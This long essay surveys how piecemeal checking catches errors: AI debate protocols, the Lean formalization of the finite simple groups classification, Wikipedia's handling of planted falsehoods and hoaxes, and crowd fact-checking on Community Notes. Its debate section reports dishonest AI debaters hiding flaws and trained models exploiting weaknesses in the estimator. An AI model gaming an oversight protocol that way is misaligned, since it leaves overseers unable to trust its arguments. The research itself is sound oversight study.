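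A judge couldn't just distrust long arguments, because the honest ones were long too. Two honest trees each had around 30 boxes, even with less than half of the argument written out. The two sides barely disagreed about the statements in the lowest boxes. Where they differed most, one debater was almost certain of a statement and the other gave it 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

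They don't report how often judges picked the wrong answer, though, so this is an observation by people who took part in many debates rather than a measured failure rate. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. Finding suitable judges was also difficult. Some of the online workers they first recruited were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so they switched to people who answered all five questions correctly on a critical reasoning test but missed at least one easy physics question.

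The problem is less pressing for journals than for debates because most authors aren't trying to mislead anyone. But an honest author can make one mistake in a long argument, and mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

Barnes and Christiano also point out that experts can be justifiably confident about many questions for which they couldn't write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Some of their knowledge comes from having seen many similar cases. A referee who says "results like this never hold up" may be right without being able to name the faulty step. Piecemeal review has nowhere to record that remark unless the organisers also ask a few people for an overall review, as Parnas and Weiss did.

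### Prover-estimator debate

In earlier forms of debate, a critic who knew that a conclusion was wrong still had to find the faulty sub-claim. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules that shift this burden to the side making the claim. One AI system, the prover, splits its claim into sub-claims. A second, the estimator, only gives each sub-claim a probability. The prover must then choose a sub-claim and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. They debate that sub-claim the same way, and continue until they reach a question a human can settle.

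Under these rules, the estimator could give each of the two RSA-2048 sub-claims a 50% chance of being true. The prover would have to show that one of these estimates was wrong, and couldn't do so without knowing where the factor was. If neither side can find the flaw, the estimator wins.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, without needing much more computing power than the prover has. They also prove that an honest prover wins against any dishonest estimator, but only if the prover can split its claim in a "stable" way into sub-claims that it can solve.

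An argument is stable, roughly, if small changes in the probabilities of its sub-claims make little difference to the probability of its main claim. Suppose an argument needs 100 independent sub-claims to be true. If each has a 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 90%. If each has a 99% chance, it is 37%. Few people can tell 99% from 99.9%, so it would be unwise to rely on such an argument. By contrast, if a conclusion needs at least two of three independent sub-claims to be true, lowering each from 90% to 89% reduces the conclusion's probability only from 97.2% to 96.6%.

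Without stability, the estimator can defeat a correct argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its sub-claims. The rules still protect against false claims in that case, but they also reject some true ones, which in peer review would be false alarms. A prover with a true claim can avoid this if it finds just one stable way to split the claim.

The engineer could play a similar role in the high-street review by giving each sub-claim a probability and letting the campaigners dispute any they thought too low. The guarantees wouldn't apply here, because they hold on average for AI systems trained on many questions. But authors usually know their own argument better than the reviewer does, so it's reasonable to make them do more of the searching.

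In an earlier version of their proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined stability using conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. The last three of the six authors found the problem and corrected the definition. The July 2026 version uses the probability of each sub-claim taken alone.

Guan and Hou (2026) tested the rules on real language models in *When Debate Fails*. The prover and the estimator, both copies of the very small model Llama-3.2-1B, debated multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger models decided the final questions. After training, the debates consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning. The models either exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative answers.

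Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what the models learn in training, and they argue that model size isn't the whole explanation. They may be right, but their experiment can't establish it, because the theorem is about skilled players and their estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability even before training. The test would have to be repeated with much stronger models.

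### The longest proof

A hidden flaw is a problem only if nobody can check every step. In mathematics, computers can now check every step of very long proofs. The parts of a proof also join exactly. If a theorem follows from three lemmas (smaller results proved along the way) and all three are true, then the theorem is true.

Even so, mathematicians working on separate parts have left gaps. The best-known case is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of operations, such as the 24 rotations of a cube that leave it looking the same. Doing two of these rotations in a row has the same effect as one of the 24, and each rotation has an inverse. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists them all: 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups.

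The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Scientific American notes that some people put it closer to 10,000 pages. Most of the results appeared between 1955 and 1983, according to Solomon's *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification* (1995). No journal could send a proof this long to three referees. Remmert and Waldecker's *Big mathematics* presents the project as a chance to study the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics.

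In 1983 Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced that the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was complete. But the proof splits into cases, and nobody had published a full treatment of one of them, the quasithin groups. Geoffrey Mason had written a long manuscript on this case, but he never published it, and it turned out to be incomplete. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with a two-volume work of more than 1,200 pages. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Harada and Solomon later filled in another omitted case.

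The quasithin case was a very large missing sub-claim. People believed that somebody had dealt with those groups, but without that case the classification would be unproved even if every other article was correct. Dividing the work did make the gap easier to repair, because Aschbacher and Smith could prove the missing case without rewriting the others.

### How a blueprint divides a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a precise language. Lean, one of the most widely used, accepts a step only if the step follows from definitions and results it already has, and it tracks any result that a contributor has assumed without proof.

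Large projects often start with a blueprint, a plan that lists the definitions and lemmas and shows which depend on which. It is much like a claim tree, except that contributors can write the exact statement of each lemma in Lean before anyone proves it. Someone can then prove one lemma by assuming the earlier ones, without needing to know how other people prove them. Lean checks each proof as soon as it is ready. Once all the proofs are finished, it can confirm that the main theorem no longer depends on an unproved assumption.

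In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, about a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists used a shared blueprint to check one research theorem. Nie and colleagues report that this took about 18 months, ending in 2022. An earlier team, which also organised its work around a blueprint, spent eleven years (about 20 person-years of work) checking a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres.

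In October 2026, Axiom Math completed the first computer-checked proof of the whole classification of finite simple groups. Its staff divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to a Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). Dozens of AI agents wrote the proofs in 24 days, and an agent that needed a result nobody had proved yet could pass the job to another. The finished proof is 43.1 million lines long, according to Cureton, Ilin and colleagues in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

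Wentworth's doubt about splitting up hard problems applies here too, because it's difficult to list all the parts of such a proof in advance. Nie and colleagues used AI to formalize a large portion of the classification in Lean, starting from 357 pages in three books. Those pages relied on results in twelve other sources, which added 680 pages, so the initial list covered only about a third of what the proof needed. Lean exposed the omissions because it rejects a proof with a missing result, but the council can't expect its reviewers to catch such gaps.

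### What the computers found

Translating the classification into Lean exposed many mistakes in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions. But Axiom also lists 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to show that the list of simple groups is complete.

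John Walter published a proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem in 1986. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true, but Walter's proof fails because it depends on an assertion that Axiom found counterexamples to. Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had worked on the original classification of finite simple groups. 虎嗅网 reports that they suggested another route, based on a theory Solomon developed in 1976. Axiom's system then proved the new result this route required.

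In Pollock's terms, the counterexamples undercut Walter's proof but didn't rebut the theorem. The new proof established the form of the theorem that the classification needed, so the results that depended on the theorem could stand.

One of several smaller problems Nie and colleagues describe is that two standard books define "type I maximal subgroup" differently. One requires a condition to hold for every subgroup of a certain kind, and the other requires it for only one of them. The definitions turn out to be equivalent, so the difference caused no error, but anyone combining results from the two books has to prove that first. The books also share a misprint in one of their definitions, so comparing them wouldn't have revealed it.

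One of these books also has a lemma that leaves out a condition it needs, that a certain number must be odd. The number is odd where the author uses the lemma, so a reviewer who saw that use could reasonably let the lemma pass, but a reviewer who saw only the lemma would be right to reject it.

### Checking what the theorem means

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but it can't check whether that statement is the one people meant. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. A mathematics blog post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false. Lean accepts this version as well formed, even though it fails because Lean counts zero as a natural number and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

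If a claim were misstated in Lean and the misstatement were false, nobody could prove it, so the mistake would soon come to light. A misstatement that happened to be true would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of it. In a pilot by Nie and colleagues, only six of ten AI translations of mathematics into Lean were correct before review.

A checked proof may also cover less than readers assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many with Lean code attached. In about 38 of 290 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena, and OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. All the code passes, but a reader would be wrong to assume that Lean had checked the conjecture itself.

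Confirming that Axiom's formal statement of the classification means what it is intended to mean involves reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups. By mid-November 2026, the blog's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups' definitions carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong one would probably have made the theorem false and so unprovable. Reading 5,600 lines is also far less work than reading 15,000 pages, and specialists could divide it, each checking the groups they know best.

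## How well does Wikipedia catch false statements?

Wikipedia usually publishes changes immediately, before anyone checks them, whereas Lean won't accept a proof until every piece is in place. Anyone can change a sentence in almost any article, and volunteers choose which edits to check. Wikipedia is therefore a very large test of what happens when many people check small statements but nobody assigns the work.

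### Who checks a statement

Suppose somebody adds "Closing the high street cut traffic by 40%" to Wikipedia's article on the campaigners' town. Software scans new edits and undoes obvious vandalism, but this sentence looks plausible. Volunteers called patrollers read recent changes across the site, and other editors keep watchlists that alert them to changes in articles they follow. Anyone who doubts the sentence can delete it, correct it, mark it "citation needed", or raise it on the article's talk page, where editors argue about wording and sources.

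This resembles piecemeal review because different people examine different statements. A "citation needed" tag even shows that the problem is missing evidence rather than a false claim. But nobody has to check any particular sentence, and Wikipedia doesn't ask anyone for a verdict on a statement, unlike schemes in which users rate social media posts. An editor who reads a sentence and finds nothing wrong usually leaves no record, so a reader can't tell a sentence that ten people have checked from one that nobody has.

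Nobody combines the findings either. Editors grade each article as a whole, on a scale from "stub" to "featured". *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) mentions an article about an invented "Bicholim conflict" that was graded a "good article" for five years.

Some language editions check edits before readers see them. In 2008 the German Wikipedia adopted Flagged Revisions, a system that hides newcomers' edits until a trusted user approves them. *Readers prefer ChatGPT over Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2023), published in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, The Signpost, reviews a study of 17 editions. The researchers found the system very effective at hiding poor edits and found little evidence that it discouraged participation overall. But it didn't measurably improve the edits people submitted, and approval can be slow. On the Russian Wikipedia in 2023, half of unregistered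 editors' changes waited more than 13 days. The English Wikipedia uses a similar system on only a small percentage of its pages.

### Planting false statements

Several people have tested Wikipedia much as the BMJ tested its reviewers, by planting errors and seeing whether anyone caught them. Alexander Halavais, a professor, added subtle false claims, such as that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years. He expected them to last, but volunteers removed them all within three hours, according to Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006). This result may overstate how well volunteers judge single statements, because someone who spots one false edit can check the same account's other edits.

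In *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008), the philosopher P. D. Magnus tried to make his false claims harder to connect with one another. In late 2007 he added 36 "fibs" to articles about philosophers and their work, such as the claim that Karl Popper once lived on a cooperative farm. His raw data, in *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, show that editors removed 15 of the fibs within 48 hours, marked three "citation needed" and left the other 18 alone.

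In the first eight hours, editors removed 14 fibs and tagged one. In the next 40 hours, they removed one of the remaining 21 and tagged two. This suggests that editors mostly check new edits, and that a false statement is much less likely to be caught once it is no longer new. About 52 hours after Magnus added a fib about David Hume, a vandal filled part of the article with obscene nonsense, and the editor who cleaned that up happened to notice the fib and tagged it.

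Even with Magnus's precautions, the removals weren't independent, since three people each undid three fibs, making up nine of the 15 removals. Attention was also uneven. Anderson (2008) reports in *48 Hours on Wikipedia* that corrections took about twice as long in articles that weren't high-profile.

In *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, Magnus (2023) repeated the experiment with the exact wording of 33 of the original fibs. He added them one at a time between July and November 2022, from various internet addresses. Editors corrected 12 of them (36%) within 48 hours, which matched his adjusted figure for the first study. He called the results "surprisingly similar". But with only 33 fibs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 53%, so the results don't rule out a noticeable improvement or decline since the first study.

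Editors didn't necessarily know that the statements they removed were false. One deleted a claim about Martin Heidegger's nickname as "undue weight to trivial assertion". Another, who removed a claim about Michel Foucault's paintings, sent a standard warning about adding content without a reliable source. Editors who delete claims for being trivial or unsourced will delete some true ones too. Magnus planted no true statements for comparison, so his experiments measure how often editors miss false statements but not how often they remove true ones.

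Such experiments also mislead real readers and take up volunteers' time without their consent. Magnus limited the harm by choosing minor details about dead philosophers, and in 2022 he removed any fib that had lasted 48 hours. These precautions also limit the findings, because editors might catch a dangerous falsehood about a medicine sooner than one about Popper's farm, and nobody knows how long the fibs he removed would have lasted.

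Gregory Kohs, a former editor and a critic of Wikipedia, ran a longer test with fewer safeguards. He put outlandish errors into 31 articles, and half were still there more than two months later, according to the South African news site IOL.

### Hoaxes that lasted

Wikipedia is much better at catching new articles that are entirely false. Kumar and colleagues studied 21,218 articles that editors of the English Wikipedia had flagged as hoaxes and then deleted. Since 2007 every new article has gone onto a list for trusted volunteers to check, and they check 80% of these articles within an hour. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of that first check, and 92% within a day.

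The list probably explains much of the difference from Magnus's results. It shows which articles nobody has checked yet, although it doesn't assign them to particular people. No similar list shows which sentences in existing articles are unchecked.

The few hoaxes that survived their first day had a 50% chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. These figures overstate how well Wikipedia catches hoaxes, because they cover only hoaxes that somebody eventually found.

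Readers often fail to catch false statements. Twenty-four of the hoaxes had more than 10,000 views each before anyone flagged them. The English article on the Warsaw concentration camp claimed for most of 15 years that the camp had gas chambers and that 200,000 people died there. Both claims are unfounded, and the article had more than 500,000 views, according to the European Jewish Congress's *Wikipedia page on Warsaw death camp was 15-year old hoax*.

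Kumar and colleagues also showed people pairs of articles, one real and one a hoax, and asked them to pick out the hoax without searching the web or following links. People were right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a computer program on the same pairs. People tended to trust articles that looked well formatted, whereas the program also used how often other articles mentioned the subject and what else the article's creator had edited. As with Ought's film reviews, some of the most useful evidence was outside the text that people were judging.

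Editors seem to rely on appearances too. Some of the articles they flagged as hoaxes were genuine, and these looked even less like typical Wikipedia articles than the actual hoaxes did.

### Footnotes that don't support the text

A Chinese Wikipedia contributor known as Zhemao produced an especially elaborate hoax. According to Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed*, she spent more than ten years creating 206 articles and contributing to hundreds more. Many of them described a great but fictitious medieval silver mine at the real town of Kashin and the wars that Russian princes supposedly fought over it.

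Zhemao's articles supported one another, so her claims appeared to have independent support. She also used at least four accounts, which made it look as though several people agreed.

In 2022 a novelist called Yifan looked up a Wikipedia footnote about medieval mining methods and found that it cited a paper on automated mining in the 21st century. Editors had seen that the articles cited sources but hadn't checked whether the obscure ones supported the text. In a claim tree, the fault would be in the step from the evidence to the statement.

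*An article is a construct* (2013), an opinion piece in The Signpost, had already described how editors tend to remove or tag unsourced falsehoods but often let them pass if they have a false reference. None of Magnus's fibs had a citation, so his experiments may overstate how often editors catch falsehoods that look well supported.

Journals can also retract genuine sources later. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026) describes an analysis of 1,181 citations of retracted papers. Editors had added just over half of the citations before the retraction, and the median time to correct these was 3.68 years. They had added another fifth after the retraction without warning readers. Corrections were faster in the physical sciences, with a median of 228 days.

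A program called RetractionBot helps with retractions by adding a prominent warning to the reference list. But someone still has to decide what to do about the sentences that relied on the paper, as the researchers point out in a passage quoted in *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2025). The researchers also found that corrections came sooner for papers that had attracted more public attention, but later for papers that other researchers had cited more often, whose failure matters most to other research.

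### The comparison with Britannica

Planted errors show how often editors catch a new mistake, but not how many mistakes articles contain. The best-known attempt to count them dates from 2005, when the journal Nature sent experts 50 pairs of science articles, each with one from Wikipedia and one from Encyclopædia Britannica, without telling them which was which. Nature received 42 usable reviews and counted 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per Wikipedia article and three per Britannica article. Each encyclopaedia had four serious errors.

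Nature's headline finding was that Wikipedia came close to Britannica in accuracy. Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) called the study worthless and demanded a retraction. It pointed out that, even by Nature's count, Wikipedia had a third more inaccuracies. It also objected to the texts Nature gave reviewers. One reviewer got only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, then reported omissions that the rest of the article covered. Another got passages from two different articles, joined by a sentence Nature's staff had apparently written.

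Britannica also complained that Nature hadn't checked what its reviewers told it. For example, one reviewer said Britannica had misspelled the name of the Italian town Crotone, but Britannica's spelling was right. Nature (2006) rejected the accusations, saying its staff had applied their judgement "diligently and fairly".

Some of Britannica's objections are strong. Someone who sees only part of an article can't reliably say what the whole leaves out, and each pair of articles had only one reviewer, so nobody could catch false alarms. But Britannica scrutinised only the alleged errors in its own articles, and somebody defending Wikipedia might have rejected some of the 162 errors alleged there. The reviewers probably also missed many errors in both encyclopaedias, given how few planted errors the BMJ's reviewers found. The study is fair evidence that both had several faults per article in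 2005 and that Wikipedia had somewhat more, but it can't support a more exact comparison, and Wikipedia has changed a lot since then.

### Statements that contradict each other

A more recent approach looks for places where Wikipedia contradicts itself, so it needs no second encyclopaedia. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called CLAIRE, which starts from an "atomic fact", a short statement that someone can check separately. A language model searches the rest of Wikipedia for passages that might contradict the statement, looks up unfamiliar terms, and distinguishes between people or places with similar names. It then scores how likely the statement is to be inconsistent, and a person makes the final decision.

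In one example, an article said François de Bourbon-Montpensier received a title in 1515, but a table in another article dated the title's creation to 1492, the year he was born. Each statement looks reasonable by itself. An editor would have to read both articles and remember the date to notice the problem.

Semnani and colleagues ran CLAIRE on 700 facts chosen at random from the English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of these, or 3.3% of the sample, contradicted something elsewhere in the encyclopaedia. The 99% confidence interval is 1.6% to 5.0%, which would correspond to between 37.6 million and 121.9 million facts across all of the English Wikipedia. Another team collected articles in which editors had tagged a contradiction and found only about 1,200.

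However, the 3.3% are inconsistent facts, not necessarily false ones. When two statements contradict each other, both count, although one may be correct. As in Duhem's example from physics, the conflict shows that something is wrong but not what. In the researchers' separate collection of 331 inconsistent facts, about a tenth of the conflicts came from differing definitions or interpretations.

This method also can't find some errors. The fib about Popper's farm would go undetected unless another article said where he lived. CLAIRE may also miss contradictions, so the researchers describe 3.3% as a minimum. They quote rates by subject, from 5.6% for mathematics to 17.7% for history, but these are hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 3.3%, and 23 confirmed cases are too few to give reliable rates by subject.

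Of the 44 statements CLAIRE flagged as inconsistent, 21 were false alarms, so an editor who acted on every flag without checking would have "corrected" almost as many sound statements as inconsistent ones. On the researchers' test set, the best fully automatic system gave an inconsistent fact a higher score than a consistent one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Much stronger models have come out since, so this figure is probably out of date.

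The system was more useful as an assistant. Eight experienced editors each spent 30 minutes looking for inconsistencies in one article with CLAIRE and 30 minutes on another with any other tools they liked. They found 64.7% more inconsistencies with CLAIRE. But the researchers chose articles they knew contained several inconsistencies, so the gain on an ordinary article could be much smaller.

Finding an error doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. The conflicting dates for François de Bourbon-Montpensier's title appeared in a published paper, but when Bayer reviewed it in December 2025, nobody had corrected them on Wikipedia.

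### When more editors help

In a 2008 study, Aniket Kittur and Robert Kraut found that extra editors improved a Wikipedia article only when they coordinated their work in a suitable way, and made it worse when they didn't. With many editors, it helped if a small group did most of the work and gave the article its structure. Discussion on the talk page didn't give large groups the same benefit.

Voters in Condorcet's model can answer separately, but Wikipedia editors have to fit their sentences into one article. If twenty people each add a true statement about the high street, someone still has to remove the repetition and notice that two of them mean different things by "traffic".

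The mix of editors may matter as well as the number. In *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (2019), Feng Shi and colleagues estimated editors' politics from their edit histories and examined about 233,000 articles on politics, social issues and science. Articles with a more politically polarised mix of editors tended to be of higher quality. This may be because opponents look for faults that allies would overlook, so their errors are less likely to coincide. But articles that attracted more attention also tended to have a more balanced mix, so attention alone may explain some of the difference.

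Both studies measured quality by Wikipedia's own grading scale, and Shi and colleagues used software to assign the grades. Those grades reflect things like structure and referencing as well as accuracy. Zhemao got one of her articles "featured", so a high grade is weak evidence that the statements in an article are true.

### Machine-written articles

A language model can produce in minutes the kind of convincing articles and footnotes that took Zhemao years, which puts more pressure on volunteers who already struggle to check obscure sources. It is hard to tell how much of Wikipedia's text comes from these models. The Signpost (2024) criticised a study that claimed to show a rise, because the study relied on detection software of doubtful reliability. The study also left unclear whether the text people actually read had become more likely to be machine-written.

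In August 2025 the English Wikipedia's editors agreed that administrators could delete a page without the usual week of discussion if it has clear signs that a language model wrote it and nobody checked the result, such as references to works that don't exist. Under this rule, one bad footnote can count as evidence about the whole page. That is reasonable when the same unchecked process produced every sentence, but it would be a poor rule for an article with fifty authors.

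AI tools could also help patrollers by opening each footnote and comparing it with the sentence it is cited for, which nobody did systematically for Zhemao's articles. CLAIRE looks for conflicts within Wikipedia, so it would miss a false statement that agrees with the other articles. Its browser extension didn't appear to be publicly available at the end of 2025.

### What articles leave out

Checking sentences one at a time can't reveal what is missing. In 2014, Jona Kräenbring and colleagues compared Wikipedia's information about drugs with pharmacology textbooks and found it 99.7% accurate but only 83.8% complete. Coverage ranged from 91% for what the drugs treat to 68% for how the body absorbs and processes them. George Bragues found no errors in Wikipedia's articles on seven major Western philosophers, but the articles covered an average of just 52% of the important themes, judged by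 the consensus of four reference works.

An omission can be as dangerous as a false statement. In 2014 Thomas Hwang and colleagues looked at Wikipedia articles on 22 prescription drugs for which the US Food and Drug Administration had issued new safety warnings. More than a year later, 36% of the articles still didn't include the warning. Every sentence in them could have been true, just as all three of the campaigners' sub-claims were true when the traffic moved to Mill Road. Patrollers check a list of recent changes, which doesn't show them what an article leaves out.

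Balance is another quality that no single sentence has. In an earlier survey by Magnus, a respondent said that Wikipedia's entry on bioethics "doesn't exactly have errors. It's just bizarre", and described its section on utilitarian bioethics as "pure axe-grinding". A "citation needed" tag wouldn't help here, because every claim in a one-sided article can have a good source.

Editors have improved balance by changing how they apply a rule to whole articles. Wikipedia requires a "neutral point of view", and early editors often took this to mean giving pseudoscience and conspiracy theories a respectful hearing. According to Sverrir Steinsson's research, described in The Signpost's *Recent research* (2023), editors of the English Wikipedia gradually reinterpreted the rule and began to identify and debunk such claims. Those who favoured fringe views lost arguments over the rule and many left,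 which made the new interpretation easier to keep.

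## How reliable are crowds at checking single claims online?

Unlike Wikipedia, some social media schemes ask ordinary users to judge one headline or post at a time, and researchers can compare the users' judgments with those of professional fact-checkers.

### Lay readers against fact-checkers

*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) made this comparison for 207 news articles. Facebook's software had selected the articles because they were widely shared, concerned politics or health, or looked likely to be false. The researchers paid 1,128 Americans to rate the accuracy of 20 articles each from only the headline and opening. Half of the raters also saw the publisher's name. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207 articles, spending up to half an hour on each.

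The professionals often disagreed. All three gave the same verdict (true, misleading, false or can't tell) on 49% of the articles, two of the three agreed on 42%, and each gave a different verdict on the other 9%. Their numerical accuracy ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 (0.56 for political articles), where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Allen and colleagues used that 0.62 as the benchmark. They put the lay readers into groups balanced between Democrats and Republicans, averaged each group's ratings, and compared that average with the average of the three fact-checkers' ratings. Groups of eight who knew the publisher reached a correlation of 0.58, not significantly below the benchmark. Groups of 22 reached 0.66, significantly above it.

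This comparison flatters the crowd, because it sets the crowd against an average of three people but each fact-checker against only one other person, and averages are less erratic than individuals. Suppose a fourth fact-checker agreed with each of the three as well as they agreed with one another. That person's ratings would have a correlation with their average of about

$$\frac{0.62}{\sqrt{(1 + 2 \times 0.62)/3}} \approx 0.72$$

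A group of 22 lay readers did slightly worse than one additional professional probably would have. That is still impressive, given that they spent about 36 seconds on each article and did no research. A group of ten cost roughly 90 cents per article.

The crowd was most reliable on articles where professional fact-checkers agreed with one another. Given one article that most fact-checkers called true and one that they didn't, a group of 26 readers rated the true one higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and at most 78% for the rest. Individual readers often misjudged headlines, so averaging their ratings mattered, as one would expect from the jury theorem.

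### Fresh stories from unreliable sites

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) gave crowds a harder test in *Moderating with the Mob*. They chose 135 popular stories from sites with a record of publishing false news and collected 12,883 evaluations within 72 hours of publication. About 90 ordinary Americans read each story in full, and professional fact-checkers judged the same stories.

*A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021) gives the team's main results. A single professional matched the most common verdict of the other professionals 72.8% of the time. Crowds that went with their own most common answer did so less than 63% of the time, and crowds of people who knew a lot about politics reached 64%. Two machine-learning methods for combining the answers did better, reaching 68%, against a professional benchmark of 69.4% for the stories in that analysis. A gap that small means little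 with so few stories, but these were also the best of several methods, so some of their success may be luck.

Sanderson and Tucker suggest three reasons why their crowds did worse than the earlier ones. Allen and colleagues included articles from mainstream publishers, showed people only the headline and opening, and used many articles that were months or years old. The age of the articles seems especially important, because people rating an old false story may already have heard that it is false. Their ratings would then partly measure how widely the correction had spread, and a crowd judging a claim on the day it appears can't rely on earlier corrections.

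The choice of claims also affects how well professionals agree. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, collected 22,349 articles from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact and found 749 claims that both had examined. After adjusting for minor differences in the ratings, they found only one conflicting verdict. The two sites can pick claims they are able to settle, whereas the three professionals in the Facebook study had to judge whatever they were given.

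### How a post gets a note

The largest working scheme of this kind is Community Notes on X, which began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. It has four stages:

1. A contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a note about it, in up to 280 characters, usually with a link to a source.
2. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful.
3. Software calculates a score for the note from the ratings.
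4. X shows the note under the post if the score is high enough. If the score is very low, the software labels the note unhelpful. Otherwise the note waits for more ratings.

Contributors therefore don't vote on whether the post is true. They vote on whether one particular note about it helps.

A simple count of votes would let the larger or more active political side decide. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe how their team at Twitter tried to avoid this. Their model treats a rating as the sum of four parts:

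$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

$\hat{r}_{un}$ is the model's prediction of how user $u$ will rate note $n$, with 1 for helpful and 0 for not helpful. The baseline $\mu$ reflects how readily people in general call notes helpful, $i_u$ is the user's leniency as a rater, and $i_n$ is the note's own helpfulness. The last term multiplies the user's viewpoint by the note's viewpoint, so it is positive when they lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways.

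The software calculates the numbers that best fit all the ratings. It infers raters' viewpoints from who tends to agree with whom, without data on who is on the left or the right. In the 2022 version, X showed a note if its helpfulness score was at least 0.40.

### Two notes with the same number of votes

Suppose somebody posts that closing the high street has halved asthma admissions, and two contributors write notes disputing it. Ten people rate each note. The raters are drivers, who have a viewpoint of +1, and cyclists, who have a viewpoint of −1. None of them is unusually lenient, and the baseline is 0.3.

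| | Drivers who rate it helpful | Cyclists who rate it helpful | Total | Helpfulness | Note's viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 8 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 8 of 10 | 0.5 | 0 |

For note A, the drivers' average rating is 1 and the cyclists' is 0, so the model has to satisfy

$$0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1 \qquad\qquad 0.3 + i_n - f_n = 0$$

which gives $i_n = 0.2$ and $f_n = 0.5$. The model puts most of the support for note A down to drivers liking a note that suits drivers, and X doesn't show it. Both groups give note B an average of 0.8, so viewpoint explains nothing and all the extra support counts as helpfulness. X shows note B.

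What if only drivers had rated note A, and all of them liked it? Then $i_n + f_n$ would have to be 0.7, and many pairs of numbers would fit. The software breaks the tie by penalising large numbers, with a penalty five times as heavy on helpfulness as on viewpoint. It would settle on a helpfulness of about 0.12, so one side's enthusiasm still wouldn't be enough. (The same penalty would slightly change the figures in the table, which leave it out.)

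This is a sensible use of disagreement, since opponents are less likely than allies to share an error. But a note that repeats a falsehood both sides believe can pass, and a correct note can fail if one side dislikes it. Wojcik and colleagues made the rule strict because they were more worried about showing bad notes than about leaving out good ones.

### Raters who act together

After adjusting for leniency and viewpoint, the model gives every rater the same influence over a note's helpfulness score. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that this helps careless or dishonest raters. The model also treats newcomers as neutral until they have rated enough notes to show a viewpoint, and neutral raters affect the score most. Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose past ratings fit the emerging consensus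 about quality. On busy notes from the months before the 2024 US election, their version needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to estimate a note's score equally well. They had no correct scores to compare against, though, so a score that settles quickly could still be wrong.

Some raters coordinate their ratings. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that refuted a story about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. Raters approved the note within about three hours. A Telegram channel then asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later it lost its approved status. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change, but researchers found at least twenty other appeals from that channel and one other. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites a simulation in which small coordinated groups could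 control which notes appeared.

Allen and colleagues suggest that platforms guard against manipulation by choosing raters and posts at random. A group that wanted to sway the result would then need many of its members to be selected. Community Notes lets people choose whether to take part and which posts to rate, which brings in more volunteers but makes them easier to organise.

### Accurate notes on few posts

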